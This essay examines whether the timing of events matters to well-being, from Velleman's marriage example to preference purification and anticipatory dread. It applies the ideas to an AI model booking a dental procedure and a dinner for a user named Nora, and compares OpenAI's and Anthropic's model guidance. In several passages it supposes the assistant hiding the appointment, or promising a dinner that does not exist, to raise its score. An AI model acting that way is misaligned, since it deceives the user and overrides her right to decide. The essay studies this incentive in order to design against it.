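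### Does the order of good things matter in itself?

Imagine two lives that contain the same amount of well-being. One starts with a deprived childhood and a difficult youth, and ends in success and a peaceful old age. The other has the same ups and downs in reverse. David Velleman argued in "Well-Being and Time" (1991) that most people would think the first life better, and that they would be right.

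He thought this because later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, not because an upward trend is good in itself. In one of his examples, a person spends ten unhappy years in a marriage and then has many happy years. In one version, the couple divorce and the person quickly finds happiness with someone else. In the other, the marriage matures, and the bad years become part of what made it work. The person may be equally happy at every moment in both versions, but in the first the ten years were simply a loss.

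Others have given order more direct importance. Franz Brentano held that a change from worse to better is preferable to the reverse, even when both contain the same total good. Michael Slote compared two politicians. One wins office late in life and does a lot of good, while the other does as much good in youth and then loses power permanently. Slote thought the first had the better life because success counts for more in maturity.

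Those who count only the sum can reasonably reply that it is hard to imagine two such lives without also imagining that the person in the rising one feels hopeful at the start and satisfied at the end. Fred Feldman, who defends a form of hedonism, argues along these lines. If we held every feeling equal, including feelings about how life is going, the difference might disappear. The reply is less effective against Velleman's example of the marriages, because someone could be equally content in both versions and still prefer the one in which the bad years helped bring about the good ones.

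Nora's month gives Velleman's view little support, because a tooth extraction doesn't make a restaurant meal more meaningful unless, say, the dinner celebrates the end of a year of treatment. If Nora knew neither date, the total would be 2 in either order, so someone who counts only the sum would be indifferent, but Brentano's view would still favour having the dinner last. The assistant doesn't have to decide who is right. If Nora wants to end with the better event and that order has no downside, her wish is reason enough to follow it. The dispute matters more when an agent helps someone plan a career or a retirement, because how one period leads to the next is then a large part of what the person is choosing.

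### Purifying preferences

Economists have a similar problem when they measure welfare. They usually assume that people are better off when their preferences are satisfied, but a person's choices often contradict each other. A common solution is to treat the contradictions as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An assistant could try to book whatever Nora would choose under those conditions.

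Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a shell that contains all the person's psychology. Economists assume the inner agent is rational without explaining how it thinks or why it should have settled preferences to recover.

One of their examples is an experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first price is too high or the second too low. In another study, workers choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier. Nora might likewise ask for a dental appointment tomorrow when her tooth aches and for one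 in three weeks when it doesn't. Even with full attention and perfect logic, she couldn't work out which of these requests is the mistake.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If several energy suppliers sell exactly the same product, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff is making a mistake, because the prices rank the options regardless of anyone's tastes. Nora would make the same kind of mistake if she paid double for an identical procedure with the same dentist on the same day. Choosing between tomorrow and day 15 is more like choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar, where the ranking depends on her tastes. Measuring happiness instead doesn't settle which date is better, because people's reports of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

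In *On the Econ within* (2016), the same three economists acknowledge that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that needs no inner agent. This version relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, instead of procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. For Nora, the assistant would look for the answer that fits best with everything else she wants and believes. That could help if one of her answers clashed with the rest, but wanting the wait to end and not wanting to pay for an earlier date can both fit well enough with her other attitudes.

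*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies the main choice that divides the competing approaches. Some keep the principle that what is good for a person shouldn't vary with context. Others keep consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that people's own choices should decide what is good for them. When Nora's choices change with the wording, an assistant can't fully respect both principles.

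An assistant can avoid much of this trouble by correcting Nora's beliefs and leaving her tastes alone. If she wants the procedure tomorrow because she thinks the tooth will otherwise fall out, and the dentist says it won't, the assistant can correct that error, but it has no error to correct if she wants it tomorrow because she hates waiting.

### A rule based on motive

This suggests a three-part rule. The assistant should follow a preference about timing when it comes from savouring or dread that the person will actually feel, which they can feel only if they know the date and have to wait. If the preference rests on a false forecast, the assistant should give the person better information and let them choose again. If the motive is unclear and the choice matters, it should ask.

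| What Nora says | Likely motive | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll worry about it every day until it's done." | Dread | Books the procedure tomorrow |
| "It'll take three hours, so I need a free day." | False forecast, if it takes thirty minutes | Tells her how long it takes, then asks again |
| "I want the month to end well." | Memory, or a view about order | Books the dinner last, since it costs nothing |
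| "Put the dinner near the end." | Unclear | Asks why, or offers particular dates |

The last request shows why the motive matters. Besides savouring, Loewenstein mentions that people may delay something because they want time to prepare or because they expect it to be scarcer, and therefore more valuable, later. If Nora wants the dinner late so that she can look forward to it, any late date will do, but she should know the date now. If she is waiting for a friend to come back from abroad, the date has to fit the friend's return. The agent could check her motive by asking whether she would still want the dinner late if she didn't learn the date until that morning.

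Forecasts about feelings are harder to correct than forecasts about facts. Nora may expect to worry about a procedure for three weeks, though she mentioned her last one only on the evening before. The assistant can tell her so. But this procedure may frighten her more, and people don't mention everything they worry about, so the record gives her reason to reconsider her forecast but doesn't justify overruling her.

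She also shouldn't have to justify her choice. If she knows the facts and simply prefers one date, the agent should go with it, because she has the right to decide how her own month goes.

### Where the rule fails

**An unaware user.** Suppose Nora has told the assistant to handle everything and never looks at her calendar. She then feels no savouring or dread, so the first part of the rule gives no reason to prefer any date. But the rule treats her knowledge as fixed, when it is partly up to the assistant. Telling her now about a dinner on day 30 would raise her total by 5.

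**Repeated postponement.** On day 29, with the dinner one day away, the rest of the experience is worth 10.9 to Nora. If she can move the booking back another thirty days, the model values it at 15. Postponing will again score higher a month later, so an assistant that honours her wish to savour the wait each time will never get her to the restaurant. It could accept the first change without comment. If she asks again, it could tell her how often she has moved the date and ask whether she still wants to go. With the procedure, the assistant also has to monitor the tooth, because the decay will get worse over time.

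**A group with mixed tastes.** Suppose the clinic will see Nora, her brother and her sister only on the same day. Nora wants to go tomorrow, and the other two want to go at the end of the month. A compromise on day 15 would spare Nora almost no dread, because by then her dread has reached 95% of its maximum. If the assistant chose by strength of feeling, it would have to compare one person's dread with another's, and it would reward whoever complained the most. Taking turns is cruder but harder to exploit. For a shared dinner, the assistant could also give people different waits for the same event by telling Nora a month ahead and her impatient brother the day before, if he has agreed to that.

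If the clinic's first opening is on day 15, Nora's total is 3.2 when she knows both dates and 7.0 when she knows only about the dinner. Under the model, the assistant therefore has a strong reason to hide the appointment and spare her the dread. Nora could lose part of that gain if she became suspicious, but the gain could be real if she trusted the assistant completely and forgot about the tooth.

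Doctors have also long been tempted to withhold information that would frighten a patient. *Withholding Information from an Anxiety-Prone Patient?* (Zaleski and Waisel, 2015) discusses a fictional patient who is so anxious before a hernia operation that her anaesthetist considers not mentioning the small risk of death. Studies have linked anxiety to more pain and infection after surgery. Even so, the American Medical Association's code of ethics treats withholding information without a patient's knowledge or consent as unacceptable. Zaleski and Waisel would make an exception only if the disclosure itself could directly cause serious harm, such as a heart attack or a suicidal crisis, and not because it might make recovery somewhat worse.

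But the patient can decline the information. If Ms Chen says she doesn't want to hear about rare risks, they think the doctor should respect that. The code also allows a doctor to delay part of the information, as long as there is a plan to give it to the patient later. Nora's assistant could offer her a similar choice before it books anything. She might ask it to tell her about the dinner immediately and about the procedure only the evening before.

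Zaleski and Waisel give another reason to have the conversation. Ms Chen's fear of dying might turn out to be a fear of not waking up from a general anaesthetic, which a regional one would avoid. If Nora is mostly afraid of the injection, the dentist may be able to numb the gum first, but an assistant that managed her dread without talking to her about it wouldn't learn what she was afraid of.

### What the specification needs

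An agent that is going to count savouring and dread needs a term for them in its objective, and a state that includes what the person expects. Without the term, the ordinary agent in the first table booked the procedure last. For Nora, the score to maximise could be

Σ [u(t) + a(t)]

where u(t) is the utility of the events on day t and a(t) is how she feels that day about what she expects to come. The second quantity is hard to measure without changing it. If the assistant asks her every morning how worried she is about her tooth, she will think about her tooth every morning. A few questions after earlier appointments would be less accurate about any one day, but they wouldn't create the dread they were supposed to record.

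The term then needs a limit on how the assistant can influence Nora's beliefs, because otherwise the assistant can raise a(t) by concealing a procedure or promising a dinner that doesn't exist. One way to set the limit is to have Nora first choose what she wants to be told and when. The assistant then works out a(t) from the accurate beliefs she would have under that arrangement, and picks the dates. It gets no credit for any feeling that depends on her being misled. This stops the assistant from gaining by keeping secrets she never agreed to, but it doesn't remove Kőszegi's problem, in which even an honest adviser's actions reveal news.

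Finally, the assistant needs a rule for when to ask. Suppose it is 80% sure that Nora wants the procedure tomorrow and not on day 15, and that the wrong date would leave her 3.1 worse off, the difference between the two in the model. Asking then spares her a loss of 0.6 on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption, including any worry the question causes, leaves her worse off by less than that. Because each question can cause worry, asking once how she likes to handle unpleasant appointments in general is better than asking about each one.

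### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, publish relevant guidance. OpenAI revised its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anthropic's guidance is a constitution for its Claude models, written by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026).

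The two companies would probably want Nora's assistant to treat her intent in much the same way. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think again, and to raise these points where appropriate. But the model should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made. If Nora asks for the last day of the month and the assistant remembers how miserable her last long wait was, it should remind her and leave the choice to her, rather than book whatever a purified Nora would want.

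Askell and colleagues want Claude to consider a person's immediate desires, their final goals and the background standards they may not think to mention. Nora's immediate desire is for two bookings, and her final goals include a healthy tooth. Her background standards presumably include not having the procedure on the afternoon before the dinner, when her mouth will be too sore to enjoy the meal. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect a user's right to make decisions about their own life. In their example, a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way.

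Both documents give reasons against hiding the appointment. OpenAI wants its models to be truthful about what they know and do, and to strengthen people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. An assistant that told Nora her week was free when it had booked the dentist for Thursday would do neither. Askell and colleagues want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If Nora had asked not to be told until Wednesday evening, waiting until then would be compatible with both documents.

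The companies differ more over care. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' well-being directly, so Claude has a reason to count Nora's dread even if she never mentions it. OpenAI describes care as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Those professional norms would include the medical rule about withholding information. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command that runs from the Spec through developers to users.

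The two approaches differ in degree. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, though they keep a few firm limits. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for judgement in situations that instructions don't cover. OpenAI's earlier *Model Spec* (2025) already told the model to ask clarifying questions when an action depended on assumptions about the user's goals. Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as the documents describe, so the guidance is weak evidence of what an assistant would do with Nora's calendar.

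Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Nora's case could easily become difficult. Suppose she has asked not to hear about the procedure until the evening before, and a week earlier the clinic calls to say that her dentist is ill. She can keep the date with a less experienced colleague or wait another ten days. Telling her breaks the agreement and starts the dread she wanted to avoid, but if the assistant decides for her, it chooses who operates on her without asking. It should probably tell her, because she agreed not to know the date but never agreed to let the assistant choose her dentist. It could have avoided the problem by asking at the start which changes she would want to hear about.
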